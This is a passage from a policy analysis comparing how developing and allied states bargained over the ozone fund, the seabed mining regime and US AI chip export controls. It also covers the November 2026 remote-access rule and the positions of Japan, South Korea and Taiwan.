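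The London amendments also put the fund under a committee of seven developing and seven industrial countries, and any vote needed a two-thirds majority overall and a majority in each group. If a developing country could not comply because aid or technology had not arrived, it could notify the other parties, who would suspend the non-compliance procedure against it while they considered the case. China's proposal came before the text, and outsiders' demands appear throughout it, so this is the strongest example of co-writing among these cases.

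The London text sets the fund at $160 million over three years and allows up to $80 million more "when more countries become Parties". Accounts of the deal sometimes say the increase depended on China and India both joining, but the documents do not name the two countries. China joined in June 1991, and the parties raised the total to $200 million, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991). India was a party by November 1992, when the Copenhagen meeting set contributions for 1993 at $113.34 million, according to UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992). Together with $53.33 million for 1991 and $73.33 million for 1992, that makes exactly $240 million.

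These were pledges, and donors paid late. The fund had received only $12.7 million by June 1991, and delegates in Copenhagen complained of serious arrears.

India and China both made concessions. They agreed to eliminate CFCs completely, ten years after the industrial countries, according to Dialogue Earth. India also wanted the treaty to compel Western companies to share their CFC substitutes. The American negotiator Richard Benedick recalled that industrial countries saw this as "environmental blackmail", and the demand failed after China softened its stance, according to The Hindu. The final text is much weaker, asking parties to take "every practicable step" to transfer technology on fair terms. India Environment Portal's *The phase continues* complains that India had expected about $2 billion but received just over $10 million, while industrial countries had made its CFC exports to other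 developing countries illegal.

The donors were careful not to set a precedent. UNEP's *Decision II/8*, which set up the interim fund, states that it is "without prejudice" to arrangements on other environmental issues. The bargaining model predicts this sort of caution.

### The deep seabed: votes without ships

Developing countries won the first rule on seabed mining, but the states with the technology stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention. Parts of the ocean floor hold potato-sized lumps of ore rich in nickel, copper and cobalt. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the "common heritage of mankind", and a UN conference negotiated the Convention from 1973 to 1982.

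Developing states feared that a few Western companies would take the metals, and those with mines on land feared falling prices. Developing states had a large majority of the votes, and they could also tie mining to the rest of the convention, which contained navigation rights the naval powers wanted.

Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave developing countries much of what they had asked for. An International Seabed Authority would license all mining and have its own mining company, the Enterprise. Each private applicant had to propose an area large enough for two mines and leave half of it for the Enterprise or developing countries. Miners had to sell their technology to the Enterprise, on fair commercial terms, if it could not buy the equivalent on the open market. The convention limited production, and three quarters of the member states could later amend the mining system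 for everyone.

The conference adopted the convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4. The United States voted against it, while Britain and West Germany abstained and then refused to sign. Companies from these countries had much of the technology and capital for seabed mining, and all three governments had passed laws to license it themselves. They lost little by waiting, because metal prices were low and nobody was ready to mine commercially.

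By November 1993 the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea had the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force a year later, almost all from developing countries. Those countries would soon be responsible for a seabed mining authority that had no mines, no technology and few rich contributors. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that rewrote Part XI, the convention's section on seabed mining, and that takes precedence over Part XI wherever they conflict.

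| Issue | Part XI (1982) | Agreement (1994) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise in some circumstances | The Enterprise buys on the open market or uses joint ventures |
| Production | Limits to protect mines on land | No such limits, and a ban on most subsidies |
| The Enterprise | States finance its first mine | No duty to finance it, and it starts through joint ventures |
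| Control | Three quarters of members can change the system for all | That power goes, and groups of major consumers or investors can block council decisions |

The agreement also reserved a council seat for the world's largest economy, which meant the United States. Developing states kept the Authority, the reserved areas and the principle of common heritage. They retreated partly because they lacked the technology, but also because the end of the Cold War had made market economics more popular and low metal prices meant they were giving up less than they had once expected. Although they had offered most of what Washington had asked for, the United States did not ratify. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law, outside the Authority.

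### How well the cases fit AI chips

Ozone is the most encouraging precedent for outsiders, but specialists have been wary of generalising from it. DeSombre (2000) calls it "remarkably particular" in the subtitle of *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*. The four technologies differ in ways that affect bargaining.

| Technology | Suppliers | Speed of change | Inspection | Civilian value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
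| Nuclear | Seven states at first, 45 in the NSG by 2008 | Slow, since reactors run for decades | Good at declared sites, where inspectors can measure material | High, mainly for electricity |
| CFCs | Few patent holders, but plants were easy to build | Moderate, as substitutes arrived within years | Fair, though states reported poorly | High, but replaceable |
| Seabed mining | A few groups of companies | Slow, with no commercial mines by 1994 | Easy, since mining needs large ships | Low for the time being |
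| AI chips | Very few, at several stages of production | Very fast | Easy to count chips on site, hard to see what they do | High and very broad |

The most important difference between the ozone treaty and AI chip controls is the number of possible suppliers. China and India could threaten to make their own CFCs, but almost no state can credibly threaten to make its own frontier AI chips, though China partly can. The rules also have different purposes. The ozone treaty needed restraint from every state, so it was worth paying reluctant states to join. Export controls are meant to keep chips from particular buyers, and a state that goes without chips does the rule-makers no harm. The ozone bargain would fit better if the rule-makers wanted every state to limit dangerous AI development, because a state that could host such work could then withhold its cooperation.

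The seabed mining regime is a closer precedent for a majority of states trying to secure shared compute through a vote. If the UN adopted a treaty requiring chipmakers to share technology, the states that control the chips could stay out of it, as the United States stayed out of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention. They would be in a stronger position than the seabed miners were, because they already produce and sell chips, and the majority would fall further behind each year it waited.

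All of these procedures are slow compared with the growth of AI computing. Under the ozone treaty, tighter limits on chemicals already listed take effect without ratification, but those agreed at the London meeting still took about eight months. The amendment that created the permanent fund took just over two years. The performance of leading AI clusters has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would nearly double in eight months and grow about sevenfold in just over two years. A higher threshold for chip exports may cover only outdated chips by the time it applies, so a state would gain more from a continuing say in how officials adjust the threshold than from a single concession.

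Inspection is less useful for AI than calls for an "IAEA for AI" may suggest. Nuclear inspectors can measure plutonium and account for it over time, which is why suppliers could accept India's separation of civilian and military sites. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but the same chips might run a hospital's software in the morning and train a frontier model at night. Even simple reporting can fail. By mid-1991, only 31 of the ozone treaty's 71 parties had supplied complete data for 1986, the baseline year for its limits.

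AI chips have high civilian value and, unlike the CFCs used in refrigerators, no comparable substitute, so a buyer has more to lose by refusing the terms. Demand for chips also makes large buyers valuable to chip companies, which can lobby their own governments, much as India's market helped it win support in Washington. That favours deals like the 2008 waiver, in which a buyer with money and a powerful sponsor gets special terms while the general rule still applies to everyone else.

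## How much room do US export controls leave for other states' strategies?

The latest US export controls, which took effect on 19 November 2026, leave a good deal of room for states that host American companies' data centres, and less for states that want to own the hardware. States that hoped to earn money by renting large numbers of chips to Chinese AI developers now need American permission. A state that wants easier terms for AI chips has to persuade only the United States, whereas India needed the consent of every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group for its nuclear trade waiver.

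### How the controls work

An exporter first has to find out whether American law applies to a chip. The law covers chips that are in the United States or were made there. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A factory in Taiwan that uses American software and machinery may need an American licence to send a chip to Brazil, even if the chip never enters the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added to this rule in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The version for advanced chips now covers shipments to every country.

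The exporter then looks the chip up on a control list, where advanced chips have the code 3A090 and computers that contain them have the code 4A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. Many chips can do about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so multiplying by length lets officials compare chips working at different precisions. Since October 2023 the strictest controls have covered data centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, along with some weaker chips that pack a lot of computing into a small area.

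The controls also depend on the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and a country can be in several of them. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Group D:1 covers other national security concerns. Group D:4 covers missile technology and includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

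A company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it wants to put them. This requirement dates from November 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed in May 2026 that it was still in force. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that the requirement treats a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, the UAE or Malaysia as Chinese.

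If a sale needs a licence and no exception covers it, the exporter applies to BIS, which may review the application with a presumption of approval, case by case, or with a presumption of denial. Two states for which sales require a licence can therefore be in very different positions, and neither has a right to a licence.

### From China to the whole world

The first US controls on advanced AI chips, in October 2022, targeted China. They depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions with slower connections that it could still sell there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that test and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China, including the Gulf states.

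In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended licensing to the whole world. This AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three tiers:

- Eighteen partners could buy almost freely. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were the only non-Western ones.
- Countries under a US arms embargo could expect a refusal.
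- Everyone else, including India, Brazil, Singapore and the Gulf states, got a national allocation, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. It came to about 790 million TPP for each country through 2027, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

For some transactions, buyers in partner countries also had to promise not to pass chips on outside the top tier, even by renting them out over the internet, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. For orders above 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive that promise before the first shipment. Japan, for example, could have bought any number of chips but would have needed permission to use them to serve Indonesia.

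The rule also controlled AI models themselves for the first time, covering the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS would by default deny licences to export these weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists several exceptions, including one for small amounts of computing power and one for manufacturing.

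### Why the tiers fell

Most exporters never had to comply with the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance deadline, the US Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

The European Commission expressed concern on the day the rule came out, and argued that selling chips to EU members was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions protests from industry and from US partners and allies before the reversal, but does not name the governments, so there is little evidence connecting any particular non-Western state with the decision.

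Commerce's announcement said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The second objection suggests that foreign governments' interests carried some weight, but an administration abandoning its predecessor's policy has reason to list every argument against it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, later examined the decision. Its *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) reports that Commerce explained its actions as necessary to protect industry from the rule's harmful effects and to keep the United States ahead in AI.

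The change of president and the chip industry's opposition were probably enough to end the rule. Every middle-tier state got relief, whether or not it had protested, so individual bargaining is a poor explanation. Foreign protests may have made the decision easier by giving the new administration a diplomatic argument for what it already wanted to do. In some cases money may have mattered more than protest, since President Trump began a tour of the Gulf on the day the decision was announced, and governments there wanted chips.

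The replacement took 18 months. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The draft would apparently have required foreign companies to invest in return for chips, according to 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, which relays a Reuters report. An American official told Reuters that the draft never got past an early stage, although BIS had submitted it as a final rule. The government gave no reason for the withdrawal, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that foreign buyers have a veto.

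India, which was in the middle tier, has kept its relief because it is not in the country groups that need licences for advanced chips, and the new rule does not add it. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil lost theirs in November 2026. They now need licences and have no national allocation, which could leave them better or worse off, depending on how BIS handles the applications.

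### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final rule", which binds companies before BIS invites comments. According to Johnson, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allowed Commerce to skip the usual notice.

The timing suggests that domestic politics and rivalry with China mattered more than any discussion with the five countries. Trump was leaving that day to meet President Xi Jinping. The Commerce Department was also under pressure after reports that it had ignored smuggling, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

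#### Five more countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, on the grounds that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction. The rule also restores the licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

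The Secretary of Commerce can add any other country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule does not require the country's consent, and it does not require the State Department's involvement if the Secretary of Commerce consults the adviser instead. A government that relies on its embassy's contacts at the State Department could therefore find out late.

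#### Renting chips from abroad

Before November, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy advanced chips for a data centre in Malaysia, but could rent the same chips from the data centre's Malaysian owner without one. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new interim final rule narrows this exemption but does not abolish it.

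Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre providing a "significant volume" of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS sets that volume at more than 12,000,000 TPP in total and will review applications case by case. The requirement covers data centres "wherever located", including in Europe and Japan, although Johnson describes them as being in embargoed countries.

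Several details extend the rule's reach:

- Morrison Foerster points out that the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones that share work as a unified whole. An operator cannot stay below it by dividing a connected system between buildings.
- The rule follows the chips after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips for local hospitals and later rents enough of them to a Chinese developer, its owner or operator needs a licence.
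- Building American chips into a foreign-made server doesn't free them. Other parts of US export law ignore small amounts of American content, but this control has no such minimum.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence, until 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, are exempt. A Chinese retailer can therefore keep renting chips abroad to rank its products. It will be difficult to check that the retailer does nothing else with them, because the same chips can train language models.

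#### Threats to governments, and limits on chip designers

The US Commerce Department says it will look for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the export-control system, or penalties against foreign companies and individuals. A government that accepts American conditions but enforces them loosely now risks its trade in other goods, which for most countries is worth far more than their data centres.

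The rule also limits states that hope to design their own AI chips. BIS already required chip factories to presume that many advanced chips were controlled data centre chips unless they could show otherwise. The new rule gives factories fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs licences. A Malaysian start-up could design a chip without using any Nvidia product and still struggle to get a Taiwanese factory to make it, which weakens its government's potential outside option.

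#### What remains of the Diffusion Rule

BIS has formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. American developers can therefore put a closed model's weights on a server abroad without a licence under that control. But BIS kept the manufacturing exception and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so a future administration that wanted to restrict many more countries would already have the legal basis for controlling chips made abroad.

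### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

Nvidia's specifications give the H100 about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can provide up to 757 H100s to companies covered by the rule without exceeding the limit. A separate Bureau of Industry and Security rule from January 2026 allows a rough check. It places Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X among chips with a TPP below 21,000, so the limit must allow at least 571 of either.

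It takes fewer newer chips to reach the limit. Each chip in Nvidia's GB200 racks has a TPP of about 40,000, so the limit is 300 chips. Four 72-chip racks total 11.52 million TPP, and a fifth would exceed the limit.

This is very little by frontier standards. A training run that takes 100,000 H100s three months would take 757 of them about 33 years. But such a cluster can still adapt an existing model, run one for many customers or train a small one. Smaller rentals of this kind remain outside the new control, so a data centre industry that serves ordinary Chinese businesses could survive.

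The limit is also fixed, so it will shrink relative to the leading clusters as they grow. A data centre of ordinary size could eventually exceed it by serving a single Chinese customer. A country like Malaysia would therefore benefit more from a formula that raised the limit as chips improve than from a higher fixed limit today.

### Why headquarters matter

Under the new rule, a data centre's treatment depends largely on who owns it and who rents it. The table shows how the rule applies to Malaysia, which is one of the five countries, and Japan, which is not.

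| Who has the chips, and what for | In Malaysia | In Japan |
|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company, for local customers | No licence, but the exporter must report | No licence |
| A local company, for local customers | Licence | No licence |
| Either company, renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Licence | Licence |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary | Licence | Licence |

In Malaysia, an American cloud company can import chips that a Malaysian competitor must apply to import, even if their data centres have the same customers and security and the chips are equally easy to steal. American ownership may reduce the risk of diversion, because a US parent company has more to lose from breaking American law. But this difference in treatment makes foreign ownership the quickest way for these five countries to get computing power.

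That suits an economy that attracts foreign investors and taxes them, but it is much less convenient for a government that wants its own companies or a public body to own the machines, as Brazil's and Indonesia's might. Such a government can still apply for licences, but doing so gives American officials a say over each expansion. A state-owned data centre also gets no credit for being under public control, even though its government may be able to inspect it more closely than an American one.

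The Gulf states' sovereign wealth funds own much of the industry and would not count as Chinese under the headquarters test. But these states are in group D:4, so they need licences anyway, and the exclusion for American-owned companies applies only to the five new countries. Chinese investment may cause further trouble. The headquarters test depends on the ultimate parent, but data centres and exporters must also investigate direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in a D:5 country or Macau. A fund that has taken Chinese partners to stay on good terms with both the United States and China can expect more questions than one without them.

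Companies from all over the world have regional headquarters in Singapore, but the test is based on where the parent company is headquartered, so a Chinese group gains nothing by renting through its Singapore office. A private start-up might move its real headquarters out of China, but a company owned by the Chinese state could hardly do so. Among companies that stay in China, the test gives the same result for a private developer with foreign shareholders as for a state-owned one, although Beijing may have much less control over the private developer.

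Conglomerates in Japan and South Korea usually have a clear parent company in a country that needs no licence. The rule restricts them little unless they want large Chinese AI developers as customers. These differences don't match the divide between democracies and autocracies. India's companies are in a better position than Brazil's, mainly because American officials consider Brazil a more likely route for smuggling.

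### What a foreign government can do about it

Anyone, including a foreign government, can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing data centres need their licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not amended the rule by early December. Comments come too late to stop it, but they could affect a later version. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) revised the controls "in response to requests from the public" for extra procedures. Those requests were for help in complying, which is easier to grant than a request to weaken the rule.

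A government would probably do best to ask for something specific, such as a definition of "linked" data centres that its engineers can apply, or measurable conditions for leaving the list of five. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how operators must add up their sites, so a government could find allies among them. Comments are also public and dated. If a later version contained wording that only Malaysia had proposed, that would be unusually good evidence that a buyer had helped write an American export control.

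Licences offer foreign governments a more private route. A government can support an application by promising inspections, security standards or restrictions on customers, and BIS can attach those promises to a particular shipment. In October 2024 BIS also allowed foreign data centres to seek approval in advance, so that suppliers could ship to them without a separate licence for each shipment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. This route favours states with capable regulators and large projects. They win only an exemption, and neighbouring states may never learn its terms.

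Governments can also negotiate over the whole rule. Washington may want them to, since Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* expected the administration to use new chip restrictions as leverage in trade talks. A country that could be added to the list at any time has a reason to offer something now. A country already on it can offer better customs checks, which is roughly what BIS says it wants, or investment and trade concessions unrelated to smuggling. Singapore and Malaysia had already tightened their own controls to satisfy Washington, but both still ended up on the list.

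A state seeking relief from US export controls may struggle to choose whom to negotiate with. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rule on remote access, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An official who can grant a licence may have no power to change the policy behind it. The policy can also change quickly. In November 2025 BIS suspended for a year an export control it had published six weeks earlier (Federal Register, 2025). A state that had made concessions to escape that control would have received the same relief as states that had conceded nothing.

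Congress can overturn a new rule through a special procedure during a 60-day review period, but this normally requires the president's signature, and presidents seldom approve overturning their own rules. Members can also challenge the administration in other ways. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the announcement abandoning the Diffusion Rule was a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. GAO concluded that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was such a rule, but only in May 2026, a year after the announcement.

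Most buyers would also find it hard to get help from Congress, because much of its pressure on Commerce has been to stop more chips from reaching China. A government seeking easier terms would need support from members whose districts gain from its purchases, as India had when its market attracted American nuclear suppliers. If Congress put those terms in a statute, the next administration would find them much harder to remove than terms set in BIS regulations.

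## Do the Asian states that supply the chip industry have more say?

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have more say than most states, but mainly over how American rules apply to their own companies. Japan kept some freedom in writing its own export law, while Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC won permission to keep equipping their factories in China. There is little sign that any of the three governments has changed who may buy advanced AI chips. Much of what they won depends on licences that Washington grants a year at a time, or on gaps in the rules that Congress is trying to close.

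### What each state supplies

Japan is strongest at the start of the production process, in materials and equipment. Japan's Nikon and the Dutch company ASML hold an overwhelming share of the market for one kind of immersion lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns through a film of water, according to *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Japan is also the leading producer of ultrapure dichlorosilane, a chemical chipmakers use to lay down thin films, according to Chan and Yamaguchi (2026) in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*.

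South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is memory chips stacked and placed beside the processor. An AI chip can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply the data, so without HBM it would sit idle much of the time. SK Hynix and Samsung are the main Korean suppliers, but Micron, an American company, also makes HBM.

Taiwan has the strongest position of the three. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures Nvidia's designs, and Taiwan also dominates chip packaging. If Taiwan stopped production, American designers could not easily take their orders elsewhere.

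### Japan's own list

After the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it asked Japan and the Netherlands to do the same, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune. Japan agreed, although its government said it was not aligning itself with the American measures. Since 23 July 2023, Japanese companies have needed a licence to export 23 types of equipment. The list includes eleven types for depositing thin films, four for lithography and three for etching, according to the IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*. Japan had previously put into national law only restrictions from multilateral control lists, as *Japan’s Latest Export Regulations on Semiconductors* points out, so the new list was a change of policy.

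The Japanese list covers every destination, not just China, but the application process is simpler for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, as Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* explains. China is not in that group.

Japan's controls were also narrower than the American ones. According to CSIS, Japanese law in 2023 did not allow Tokyo to stop a buyer in a second country from reselling a Japanese machine to China. Japanese engineers living abroad could work in advanced Chinese chip factories, which American law forbids US engineers to do. Japan also had no system for screening investment in foreign chip companies on security grounds.

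The most valuable difference may be in servicing. Japan and the Netherlands let their companies maintain machines already in Chinese factories, even types they can no longer sell there, while American toolmakers are not allowed to service advanced Chinese factories. Servicing can bring in up to a quarter of a company's income, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

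Japan therefore adapted a foreign rule at home. Its position in the supply chain probably helped, since American officials accepted the weaker version for more than three years. But some of the differences come from Japan's existing law. For example, Japan would have had to amend its foreign exchange act to restrict its citizens abroad.

### Congress tries to close the gap

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would end much of this freedom. Its main targets are ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. As introduced in the House in April 2026, the bill would work as follows:

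1. American officials would have 150 days to persuade allied suppliers to match US controls on equipment and servicing. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for allies already taking verifiable steps.
2. If an ally had not done so by the deadline, the United States would apply its own controls to that ally's exports.
3. If the ally complied later, Washington could lift those controls, but would have to restore them if the ally weakened its law.

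Under the bill, an ally could choose different legal wording as long as its controls had "the same practical effect". Japan could therefore keep its neutral-looking list, but would lose the differences that matter commercially. This is a good example of what Gruber calls go-it-alone power, because Japan would lose its present arrangement whether or not it cooperated. It could choose only whether to write the restriction itself or have Washington write it.

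*美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* (권, 2026) reports that on 8 December 2026 the House Armed Services Committee published a defence bill that includes the MATCH Act, and that the House could vote on it that week. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so attaching the act makes it much more likely to become law.

The Netherlands has openly fought the US chip export control act. It has perhaps the strongest chokepoint of any state, because ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that his main priority was to get the act out of the defence bill, according to *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. He has also argued that the act puts Europe at a disadvantage (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs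 bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The prime minister called it "extremely unwise" and planned to raise it at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (2026) in China's Global Times. But the act was still in the text the committee published a few days later.

Allies have defeated American controls of this kind before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments ordered the companies to resume, and Washington withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk doubts this will happen again, because European leaders considered the pipeline vital to their energy supply, whereas the MATCH Act mainly threatens the revenue of particular companies. The pipeline order also came with little consultation, while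 Washington has been negotiating over chipmaking tools for years.

### South Korea's factories in China

South Korea's main dispute with Washington is about factories that make ordinary memory. Samsung produces NAND flash, which stores data, in Xi'an. SK Hynix produces NAND in Dalian and DRAM, a computer's working memory, in Wuxi. All three plants use American equipment.

In 2023 the Biden administration gave both companies validated end-user (VEU) status, a standing authorisation to import most American equipment without a licence. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end this status (*Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs*, 2025). It said it would license the companies to keep running their existing plants, but not to expand or upgrade them. BIS said the status put American companies at a disadvantage, but The Diplomat (2025) pointed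 out that no American company still had a chip factory in China, since Intel had just completed the sale of its facilities there to SK Hynix.

American officials estimated that the Korean plants might need up to 1,000 approvals a year without the waiver, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. The Commerce Department therefore proposed to Korean officials that it issue annual licences. Each company would list the types and quantities of equipment it needed for the year, and the department would review the whole list. Washington granted the first of these licences, for 2026, a day or so before the waiver expired on 31 December 2025.

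TSMC lost a similar waiver for its plant in Nanjing and also received an annual licence, according to IBS Electronics, a components supplier that relays a Reuters report. This suggests that Korean diplomacy alone doesn't explain the outcome. Washington may have wanted to avoid disrupting chip supply. TSMC's original waiver never appeared in the Federal Register, the official record of US regulations, according to Fortune (2025). This fits the bargaining model's prediction that states or companies with special terms will come under pressure to keep them quiet.

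The annual licences have not given South Korea much room to bargain for more. Solidigm, an American subsidiary of SK Hynix, planned to invest $45 billion in two NAND factories in New York, partly with revenue from higher output in Dalian. Lee (2026) recounts in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that the Commerce Department was reluctant to allow the equipment needed for that output into China, because it might expand or upgrade the plant. According to 권, Reuters reported on 4 December 2026 that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan, although the company says it has no settled plans. If the report is right, even a planned $45 billion investment in the United States was not enough to loosen one condition on a factory in China.

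By 9 December the two Korean companies had reportedly not received their licences for 2027. That may mean little, since the 2026 licences also came at the last minute, but waiting for a licence each year makes it difficult to run a factory that needs years of planned investment.

The MATCH Act offers the companies more durable protection by exempting existing factories in China whose owners and ultimate parents are headquartered outside the "countries of concern". 홍 (2026), in *美, 對中 반도체 규제 강화...삼성·SK 中공장은 예외*, writes that this spares Korean companies a direct hit. Unlike the licences, the exemption is part of a general rule and would cover any qualifying foreign company. But it was already in the bill introduced in April, so the published drafts do not show whether Seoul had asked for it. It would not cover factories built later, and the companies would still need their annual licences.

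The US rule of November 2026 also weakened South Korea's position. It narrowed a fast track that chipmakers used to process orders from designers in third countries, which affects Samsung's contract manufacturing and Korean packaging firms, according to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*.

### Taiwan's lists and its security

In June 2025, Taiwan added 601 entities to its own export-control list, including Huawei and China's leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). This brought the total to 10,844. Taiwanese officials said the additions mainly followed lists from the UN Security Council and "friendly countries". The United States had restricted Huawei and SMIC years earlier. Taiwan had its own security reasons for adding them, but the evidence suggests that it was adopting decisions made by others.

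Taiwan depends on American protection, so bargaining harder would be dangerous. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and the United States supplies the island with weapons under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979. If Taiwan threatened to withhold AI chips from American companies, it would put that support at risk, and TSMC would lose its most important customers. Taiwan's control of fabrication gives Washington a strong reason to protect the island, and that is probably worth more to Taipei than influence over export thresholds.

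| State | What it or its companies obtained | Changed rule or exemption? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Its own equipment list, with servicing in China still allowed | A different rule at home, while the US rule stayed the same | Congress may impose matching controls |
| South Korea | A standing authorisation, then annual licences | An exemption for two companies | Licences for 2027 reportedly not yet issued |
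| Taiwan | A waiver, then an annual licence for TSMC in Nanjing | An exemption for one company | Subject to annual approval |

### Why the leverage is hard to use

A supplier that Washington depends on may still be vulnerable to American pressure. ASML's lithography machines and the etching tools of Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest equipment maker, rely on some American technology, so Washington can restrict their sale under the foreign direct product rule. The MATCH Act would extend the controls to machines with any controlled American content. If Tokyo allowed a sale that Washington opposed, Washington could cut the manufacturer off from American technology or fine it.

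Restricting exports also reduces the supplier's own sales. When Japan introduced its controls, around ten Japanese companies expected to be affected, and DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, judged them more exposed than their American and Dutch rivals because they had larger shares of the Chinese market. Chinese toolmakers can take over some of this business. The Thai business news site bangkokbiznews (2026) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix have been quietly testing Chinese equipment, which costs 20–30% less than Western machines. This gives the Korean companies an alternative, but using it would take sales from the toolmakers whose market position gives Japan its leverage.

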